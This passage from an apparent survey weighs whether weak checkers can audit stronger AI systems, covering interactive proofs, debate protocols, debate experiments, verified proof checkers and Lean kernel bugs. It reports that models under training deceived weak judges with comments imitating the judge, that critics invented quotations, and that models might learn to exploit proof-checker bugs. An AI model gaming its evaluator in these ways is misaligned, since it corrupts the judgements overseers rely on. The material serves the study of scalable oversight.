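Two other papers try to derive limits from information theory using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) encodes an input, an AI system's output and a safety policy as one string x. Its theorem states that any sound theory whose proofs a computer can list has a threshold such that, for any n above it, the theory never proves a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

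To see why, suppose the theory proved such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one for a given n, and output the x in that proof. The program consists of a fixed amount of text plus about log n digits to specify n. For large n, it is shorter than n, so x has complexity below n, which contradicts the proof.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. But the difficulty lies entirely in proving that a case exceeds that complexity. Suppose the policy is that a car's commanded speed must stay below 50 km/h, and a string records both the speed and the car's sensor data. Even if the sensor data are as random as possible, a checker can read the speed and confirm that it is 40 without proving anything about the string's complexity.

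Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This may be good engineering, but it could not avoid the limit if the limit were real. The paper already defines certification as the existence of a proof in the theory, and attaching proofs to outputs does not create proofs where none exist.

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a similar argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* to conclude that every set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through. The unprovable statement is again about length, that every algorithm that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n. A filter can block the prompt without proving this. A filter that blocked every prompt would let no harmful ones through, though it would be useless. Vassilev's catalogue of actual attacks, many of which exploit ambiguous language, is a better reason to doubt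 guardrails than the theorem.

### Networks that nobody designed for proof

The successful cases so far have involved programs that people wrote to be verifiable. Developers choose a neural network's architecture, but training sets its parameters, and nobody writes down why those parameters work, so there is no loop invariant to attach to the network.

Some networks can still be verified. In many of them, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a verifier knows which units are on, meaning their inputs are positive, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can handle. Young notes that Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, but Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks this size with a method that avoids examining most of the patterns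 one by one. The networks were part of a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions between drones. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

Later verifiers have handled much larger networks, but for narrower properties. In 2022, the annual competition for such tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The task was to prove that slightly changing some pixels in a given picture could not change the label. Such a proof applies only to that picture and small variations of it, and it does not show that the label was right. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, and the questions people ask about language models are rarely about small changes to one input.

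For language models, researchers can instead certify steps around the model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes several such certificates, including ones for whether sources support an answer and whether an agent's action meets stated conditions. Another concerns how much edits to a text change its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the system. This certificate is sound, but it depends on a mathematical condition that held for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. An attacker who can choose a query's length can therefore easily write one that the guarantee doesn't cover.

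### What to prove

Even with a complete proof method for large networks, someone would still have to specify the property to be proved. This was easy for the memory slots. It is much harder for "causes no harm", because the specification would have to describe the people and systems that an action might affect. A proof can show that a program sends only well-formed requests to a website, but showing that none of them could trigger an unknown bug there would require a model of the website that includes the bug.

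Language adds another problem, which Vassilev illustrates with a user who asks how people break banks' encryption. A historian, a student of cryptography or a thief could ask this in the same words. If a rule depends on who is asking and why, checking the text against it cannot tell these users apart.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) tries to turn this difficulty into a theorem. Young treats the true status of each case, harmful or not, as a random variable and measures how much information a written specification provides about it. Suppose half of all cases are harmful and the specification classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The true status then carries one bit of information per case, and the specification provides about 0.53 bits of it. Young proposes the ratio of the information provided to the total, here about 0.53,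 as a measure of alignment and claims that it must be below 1 for an ambiguous concept such as harm.

The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about their source. The inequality allows a ratio of exactly 1, so to get a strict gap, Young also assumes that harm is external to anything the system can represent. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The ratio could still be worth measuring, for instance by asking how often people disagree about the same medical case, which Young suggests as future work. Where people disagree, a proof can show at most that a system follows one side's definition.

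Engineers can avoid having to define harm by setting and verifying limits on things they can measure. Young suggests hardware that restricts a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software does, much as a circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is too high, whatever the cause. Such limits would rule out many serious accidents. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for a system that acts by writing text.

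## The reply that a weaker checker can audit a stronger system

A proof-carrying program can come from a system far more capable than the computer that checks its proof. Under Gumbau Mezquita's weak-or-strong dilemma, an auditor must either match the power of the system it audits or have blind spots, which leaves little room for such arrangements. This is the first disagreement between critics and defenders that mathematics can partly settle. A weak checker can do much better than the dilemma suggests, as long as someone can precisely state the claim it has to check.

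### Checking a matrix product

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check matrix multiplication. Suppose an untrusted computer receives two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, and returns a table C that is supposed to be their product. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' checker does this instead:

1. Toss a coin n times to get a list r of n zeros and ones.
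2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the results of steps 2 and 3 differ.

Multiplying a table by a list takes n² multiplications, so one round takes 3n². A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. For a wrong one, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the computer returns 51 in place of 50, the four possible lists give these results:

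| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Every wrong C fails the check for at least half of all lists. If C has an error in column j and all the coins except the jth are fixed, changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results, so at most one of its two values can let the error go undetected. With fresh coins each round, a wrong C passes all 20 rounds with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For tables with 10,000 rows, the 20 rounds take 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for recomputing the product.

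Freivalds' check works only if the computer does not have r before it returns C. Otherwise, it could choose a wrong table that passes. Gumbau Mezquita's evading systems rely on this kind of advance knowledge of the auditor's tests. The check also depends on algebra, which makes a single wrong entry visible in half of all possible tests. Random testing alone would not be enough, as the program that deletes a file only on input 7919 shows.

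### Checking one answer at a time

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general definition. Let P be a program that is supposed to compute a function f. A program checker for f receives P and one input x, and it may also run P on other inputs. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects.

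If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to take less time than computing f, not counting its runs of P, so that it could not simply redo the calculation.

Rice's theorem does not rule out this kind of checking, because the checker never has to decide whether P is correct in general. It checks each answer separately. The drawback is that nobody learns in advance whether P is reliable.

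One of their checkers deals with networks of points and lines. Two networks, G and H, are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. No known method decides this in polynomial time for all networks. If P reports that G and H are not isomorphic, the checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct P always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled network gives no information about which one the checker picked, so P's answer matches the checker's choice only half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of error below one in a million. If P reports instead that the networks are isomorphic, the checker can use further runs of P to find a relabelling and test it directly.

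P does all the difficult reasoning in this example. The check is almost a self-audit, except that a small outside program chooses the questions and P cannot determine which answers would look consistent.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, described interactive proofs. In these, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier is limited to polynomial time but can use random numbers. If the claim is true, an honest prover must succeed with high probability (completeness). If it is false, no prover may succeed with more than a small probability (soundness). Unlike the completeness and soundness of an auditor that never errs, these conditions allow some error, but repeating the protocol can make its probability arbitrarily small.

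Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result known as Shamir's theorem, or IP = PSPACE. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found the main technique shortly before. It lets a verifier check how many ways there are to make a logical formula true without trying them all.

Take the formula "x or y", which is true for three of the four settings of x and y, and a prover that claims the number is four:

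1. The verifier replaces the formula with x + y − xy. This equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, but it also has a value for every other pair of numbers.
2. The prover must add up the expression over y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open. The correct result is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to three. To support its claim of four, the prover has to send something else, such as the constant 2.
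3. The verifier picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify its value at x = r. The correct value is r + 1, so the prover is now defending a false claim unless r happens to be 1.
4. The same step for y leaves a claim about a single random point, which the verifier works out for itself from x + y − xy.

A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds, one for each variable. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim in one round almost always leads to another in the next, until the last claim, which the verifier can check. If no variable has a power above three and the verifier works modulo a prime near 10¹⁸, it accepts a wrong count with probability at most 300 in 10¹⁸. Shamir extended the method to formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there is", which can express any problem in PSPACE.

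### What the theorem does to the hardness objection

Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma, that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, applies to a verifier that works alone and never errs. A verifier that can question a strong prover can check any property in PSPACE in polynomial time, with a negligible chance of error. The problem is as hard as before, but the prover does the hard computation. An adequate auditor therefore need not be as powerful as the system it audits.

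The prover still has to be powerful enough, and no real AI system would be for the hardest PSPACE problems. If the audited system acts as the prover, it can also refuse to help, but then it gets no certificate.

The claim must also be formal. To prove something about a language model in this way, someone would have to write down the exact computation, including every parameter, and a precise test for a violation. The prover also cannot convince a verifier of properties outside PSPACE, such as that an arbitrary program will never delete a file on any of infinitely many inputs.

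Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train models to prove to a verifier that their answers are correct, and call them self-proving models. In one of their examples, a model finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers and adds a short proof. For 21 and 15, it might answer 3 and give the equation 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 3 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 21 and 15 must also divide 3 × 15 − 2 × 21, which equals 3, so none can be larger than 3.

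According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), such a model comes with the same protection against false answers as any interactive proof, but it only has to prove its correct answers on average over some range of inputs. This is a much better guarantee than self-critique provides in constitutional AI, where nothing outside the model tests the critique. However, it is available only for questions that already have an interactive proof.

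### Debate before a human judge

Many questions about an AI system's behaviour depend on what people would think of it. Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE has to turn the whole computation into polynomials, which nobody can do with a person's judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false once a computation may consult a black box such as human judgement.

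The best-known way around this is to add a second prover. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in short turns, with a human deciding which was more truthful and useful. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

A board game shows why debate could help a weak judge. Suppose the claim is that White can force a win within 50 moves. Nobody can search all the lines of play, but if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to look at the final position. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. Irving and colleagues proved that debates of this type can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, and the result still holds when the judge is a black box.

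Perfect play in a debate may take exponential time, however, so a real debater might lose while defending the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed "doubly-efficient" protocols, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation. Their example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. One model would write the contract and argue for every passage, the other would challenge one passage, and a person would examine only that passage.

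In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s logic gates, the judge needs about log₂ s bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more to check it. For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge would read about 33 bits. The first debater has to write out all billion results, and the second has to find the error among them.

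### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out every step of an argument is often impractical, so a debater might say only that a claim holds because ten smaller claims hold. The opponent picks one of the ten, the first debater splits it again, and after a few rounds the question is small enough for the judge to answer. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could defeat this procedure with what she called an obfuscated argument.

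*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two huge primes, and suppose a debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that x is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But to identify a false claim, the opponent would have to find a factor of x, and no one knows a fast way to do this, which is what keeps widely used encryption secure. The opponent picks a range, probably the wrong one, and loses the debate even though it is right that x is not prime.

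In prover–estimator debate, the opponent, called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits the claim as before, and the estimator states how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and together. If one of the ten is false and neither system can tell which, the estimator can give each smaller claim a 90% chance and the argument as a whole no chance. The prover earns points only by choosing a smaller claim and correctly stating whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. It will usually choose a true one, for which 90% is off by ten percentage points, so it gains little. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimate with a human judgement.

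Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover from gaining on average. How much more it needs depends heavily on the number of smaller claims, q, into which the prover splits a claim each round. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims cause only small errors in the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that a majority did. A 1% chance of error in each study leaves at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. In an argument that needs all ten of its steps, the same 1% can add up to 10%, and with a thousand steps there may be no assurance that the conclusion is right. The protocol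 can reject such an argument even when it is correct. Stability is also hard to define properly. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong for this reason, and three researchers who then joined the paper repaired it.

Chen and colleagues do without the second debater, but they need a similar condition. Their single-prover protocols cover "robust" computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the human judgements change. The verifier can then check a random sample of the judgements. If, say, at least 1% of them are wrong, 500 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing all the wrong ones. The contract with the costly comma is not robust, because a single bad passage can ruin it. Chen and colleagues suggest building in redundancy, such as asking several people the same question.

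None of these protocols tests whether the human judgements are right. The theorems assume that a person would judge each small step correctly, so they can guarantee at most the conclusion that careful people would reach if they checked everything. For a claim such as "this reply manipulates the user", people may disagree about the smallest steps as much as about the whole claim.

### Experiments with real judges

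The theorems are about ideal players, so experiments have to test whether people and language models behave enough like them. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people normally use AI systems this way, and that judges in several earlier experiments did worse under consultancy than under debate. In those experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would if the model could choose its answer.

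*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who often started out mistaken. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In the table, p is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the exchange had no effect.

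| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate improved people's accuracy, but only to 57.6%, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it is not evidence of a real effect. Most AI judges showed no comparable gain, and some became less accurate.

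A second experiment suggests why the results vary so much. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles. Another copy of the model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

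In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory of interactive proofs, in which the verifier must carry out its checks and gains nothing from a prover that knows no more than it does. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so a single critique may be enough when the models are not in training.

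### What training does to a debate

Auditing is harder when developers train a system against the auditor's verdicts, because training rewards whatever gets past the auditor. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the simpler set-up, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate set-up, the trained model also played a critic, and received a higher reward in that role the less the judge believed the solution. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

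Without a critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written to look like the judge's own. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and its verdicts became less reliable. The model's real accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

With a critic, the judge's reliability and the model's accuracy both held up much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop training at the right time.

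In early trials without a word limit, the critics wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words, and they think critics will exploit the judge by default without such limits. When they weakened the judge further, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Adding a rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. Using the correct answers to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth worked only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise the truth well.

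In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment found a similar pattern without retraining the models. Its researchers generated 50 solutions per problem and selected those that a weak judge preferred. On a set of programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most persuasive critiques brought no clear further gain, and on formal mathematics a rebuttal round lowered accuracy. The main tests covered only 28 problems, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

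### A robot that waits for the verdict

One impossibility proof appears to rule out interactive auditing. In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, a report from Utrecht University, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) consider a verifier that can read a robot's program, choose the situations the robot meets, and watch it for a finite time. The verifier must then say whether the robot will always have some property, such as obeying traffic rules. They prove that no such verifier is right about every robot, even if the verifier is not an algorithm.

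Their robot resembles the three-line program, but it does not have to compute the verifier's answer in advance. It behaves well during the test and waits:

1. If the verifier answers "yes", the robot starts to break the rules, so the answer was wrong.
2. If the verifier answers "no", the robot goes on obeying them, so that answer was wrong too.

The proof assumes that the robot can see the verifier's progress and verdict. It also assumes that the verifier is deterministic and always gives a definite answer, and that if it would fail a robot in any one test, it answers "no" in every test of that robot. Finally, earlier good behaviour or idling must not make up for a violation of the property, which is a reasonable assumption when the property is obeying the law.

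This does not conflict with IP = PSPACE. In an interactive proof, the claim is already true or false before the questioning starts, and a wrong matrix product stays wrong whatever the checker decides. But the robot's future conduct depends on the verdict, so the verifier's answer can change the fact it is judging. An auditor can avoid this problem by abstaining, or by reading the robot's program and refusing to certify the robot if the program reacts to the verdict. Keeping the verdict secret would help less than one might expect, because a robot that finds itself on a public road can guess that it passed.

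Nobody can yet reliably tell by inspecting a trained neural network whether its behaviour would change after approval, so the Utrecht robot illustrates a real worry. But a verifier that checks each action as it happens, as Blum and Kannan's checkers do with answers, does not have to predict what the robot will do later. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say their result also excludes "ethical governors", devices meant to block a robot's unethical actions as it works. Their theorem does not show this, because it concerns a verdict on all of a robot's future behaviour, and a governor needs no such verdict to stop a car at a red light.

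### Evidence that would settle the question

For formal claims, the question is settled in the defenders' favour. We don't yet know whether a weak judge can reliably audit a stronger system when the claims are informal and the system has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The most direct test would be to repeat the training experiments with a growing gap in ability between judge and debaters. If the judge's error rate stayed level as the gap widened, perhaps with the help of more rounds, that would be strong evidence against the dilemma. If the error rate rose steadily whatever the protocol, Gumbau Mezquita would be right in practice even though the general argument fails.

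Early results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round of debate could make up for a weaker judge, but only in mathematics and with a judge from the same model family as the debaters.

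Such experiments would also need tasks whose answers are hard to formalise but eventually become known, such as forecasts, or reports in which researchers have planted errors. The debaters should include models trained to deceive. Kenton and colleagues only instructed theirs to mislead, and training soon overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Researchers should also reward debaters for building obfuscated arguments and count how often these fool the judge, because prover–estimator debate is so far supported by a proof but has not been tested in this way.

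## Proof checkers and compilers that have been checked with their own tools

A small proof checker can audit the work of a far more capable AI system, but only if the checker is correct. Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project (Invited Paper)*, points out that people seldom verify proof checkers, although every project that uses one depends on it. The seL4 proof, for example, depends on Isabelle. A few groups have tried to verify a checker, sometimes with the checker itself. Gödel's second theorem rules out complete success, so their work is good evidence of what a partial self-audit is worth.

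### HOL Light

HOL Light is a proof checker for higher-order logic, in which statements can be about functions and properties as well as individual objects. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml code, can create theorems, so a mistake elsewhere in the program should not produce a false theorem. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison built a detailed model of the kernel inside HOL Light and proved two results about it.

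Ordinary HOL Light can prove that a weaker system without the axiom of infinity is consistent. This axiom states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, every type of object can be interpreted as a finite set, and all these finite sets fit inside one infinite set, which ordinary HOL Light has.

The other result concerns the full logic, which includes the whole numbers, all sets of whole numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on. HOL Light cannot prove that any single set is large enough to hold them all, so Harrison added an axiom that such a set exists. The axiom is uncontroversial because standard set theory implies it.

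HOL Light therefore did not prove its own consistency, but the results still address the bugs that worried Harrison. Nearly all past implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables. HOL Light allows two variables to share a name if they have different types. Suppose a function takes a truth value x and always returns a different variable, also named x, whose type is open. If a user sets the open type to "truth value", the kernel must rename one variable, or the two merge and the function returns its input. A mistake like this leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so even the proof about the weaker system would have exposed it.

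Harrison left out the rules for introducing definitions, although an early version of HOL, from which HOL Light descends, had an error in those rules. The trusted base also included OCaml, its compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Harrison knew that OCaml let programs alter a string after creating it, which could let them get around the kernel's protection.

A bug in HOL Light could also have let through an invalid proof that the kernel was correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had encountered elsewhere would turn up in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs for a second check in Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a different internal design.

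### Thompson's compiler

In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that defeats self-inspection. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which the computer runs. Developers usually build a new compiler by compiling its source with an earlier version. Thompson's corrupted compiler made two hidden changes:

- When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a back door.
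- When it compiled a compiler's source, it added the code for both changes to the new compiler.

The attacker could then restore the compiler's clean source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the corrupted executable would produce another corrupted executable. Comparing the new executable with the old one would not reveal the corruption, because the two would be identical.

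Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) answers the attack with a test that uses a second compiler, T. Let A be the suspect executable and s its source code.

1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B. The file differs from A because T generates different machine code, but B should behave as s prescribes.
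3. Compile s with B to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of s, A and B both behave as s specifies, so they translate s into the same file, and C matches A. If A contains hidden code that is not in s, C will lack that code and will not match A.

The test assumes that T does not add the same hidden code when it compiles s. T may have other bugs or back doors, as long as they do not affect this compilation. The compilers must also produce the same output every time, and the tester has to trust the computer and the comparison program. Wheeler proved that the test works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

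It would be hard to test a language model this way, because repeating the training with different software would almost certainly produce different parameters, and nobody can read the training data as a description of what the model should do.

### Candle and CakeML

Another approach is to verify the compiler. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extended Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler (Kumar 2016). The CakeML team ran this compiler on its own source inside the logic of HOL4, another proof checker. This produced an executable compiler and a proof that it follows its source, so no earlier CakeML executable could have inserted hidden code.

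Oskar Abrahamsson, Ramana Kumar and colleagues built on this work in *Candle* (2022), a working copy of HOL Light. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the machine code that the computer runs, so it closes most of the gaps Harrison left.

HOL4 has essentially the same logic as Candle, so Gödel's theorem applies here too. Like Harrison's result about the full logic, the proof has to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists. The trusted base still contains HOL4, a mathematical model of the processor, the operating system and the hardware. HOL4 runs on an unverified compiler, which someone could in principle corrupt so that HOL4 accepted a false proof about Candle. The attacker would have had to anticipate this proof, however.

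### Rocq

In the proof assistants Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type. The kernel checks a proof by checking the program's type. This requires a more complicated kernel than HOL Light's. Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) report in *Coq Coq Correct!* that people found about one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel.

Sozeau and colleagues wrote a new type checker for most of Coq's theory and used Coq to prove it correct. They also verified the step that strips types and proofs from a Coq program to make it executable. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) adds a proof that the checker is complete, meaning it accepts every correctly typed program in the theory it covers.

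As *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) points out, the proof assumes normalization, the property that simplifying any correctly typed program eventually ends. Normalization implies consistency, because any proof of a contradiction could then be fully simplified, and no fully simplified proof of a contradiction exists. If Rocq is consistent, it therefore cannot prove normalization for its own full theory, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

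Researchers can prove normalization outright for smaller theories. Barras and Werner did so in the 1990s for a version of Coq's theory without inductive types, which are data types such as numbers and lists that users build up from basic cases. *McTT* (2025) describes a Rocq-verified kernel for a core type theory, with proofs of both normalization and consistency. As with Harrison's weaker system, these proofs are possible because they use a stronger theory than the one being checked.

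The trusted base of the verified Rocq checker also includes the test that recursive functions terminate, which has caused soundness bugs. The checker lacks some features and so cannot yet process Rocq's standard library, but the work has uncovered a bug in Rocq itself.

### Lean4Lean

Lean's official kernel is a C++ program. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a second checker that closely follows the official one but is written in Lean, so that people can use Lean to prove theorems about it. Lean4Lean is fast enough for everyday use. It took about 59 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the code it depends on, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel.

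Carneiro has proved much of the type checker correct. For example, if it reports that two expressions are equal, they are equal under Lean's rules. The proof relies on unproved conjectures about those rules, partly because Carneiro's earlier proof of some of them contained an error. It does not yet cover inductive types or the function that adds new definitions and theorems to a library.

Carneiro aims to show that the Lean4Lean checker follows Lean's rules, not that the rules are consistent. He could not assume normalization, because some computations in Lean never end. Lean4Lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls, which amounts to abstaining. This limit was high enough to check all of Mathlib.

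Even this unfinished proof exposed a serious bug in the official kernel. Lean stores a 20-bit number with each expression to show whether it depends on outside variables. For some very deeply nested expressions, the number became too large for 20 bits. The program then printed an error message and continued with zero, as if the expression depended on no outside variables. An attacker could have used this to prove a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug by working backwards from a failed attempt to prove a theorem about the code, and Lean's developers fixed it. Ordinary tests would probably have missed it, since few people write expressions nested millions of levels deep.

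### AI-written proofs

AI companies now release proofs of major mathematical results together with versions in Lean. As with proof-carrying code, readers need to trust only the checker and the formal statement, which may not mean what it seems to mean.

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example of a misleading statement. One line of code makes Lean interpret the plus sign as multiplication. Lean then accepts a proof of "1 + 0 = 0", because 1 × 0 is 0. The kernel worked correctly, and Lean's official tools reported no problem. In a later discussion, Rute warns that AI systems may also exploit quirks of Lean, and that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

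In 2026, people using AI also found several bugs in the kernel itself. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel obtain a proof of anything. Later that month, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, by exploiting a different bug. In September, Lean's notes reported three more ways to derive a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Lean's developers fixed all of these bugs.

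AI also helped people find faults around the kernel. While using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review, the security company Trail of Bits found a fault in a function that splits strings. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the company used this fault to make Lean mark an absurdly short proof of the theorem as correct. In *Who watches the watchers* (2026), a Claude agent helped test a Lean-verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime system, the code that supports every running Lean program, and a way to crash an archive reader that nobody had written a specification for. Both faults were in code the proofs didn't cover.

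In the slides for a 2006 talk, Harrison described the "robust view" that bugs in proof checkers are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. This view is reasonable when errors are accidental, but less reassuring when someone searches for a bug that would let a particular false proof pass, as Kumar and Trail of Bits have shown. Lean's developers note that the September bugs require deliberately constructed input. The bugs therefore matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources, which include AI systems.

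Training an AI system on Lean's verdicts would also reward proofs that exploit a bug in Lean, so the system could learn to cheat without being told to. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether AI systems will learn to do this. One of them, Max, expects that they will, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train on formal proofs and reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat.

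### Checking the proof again

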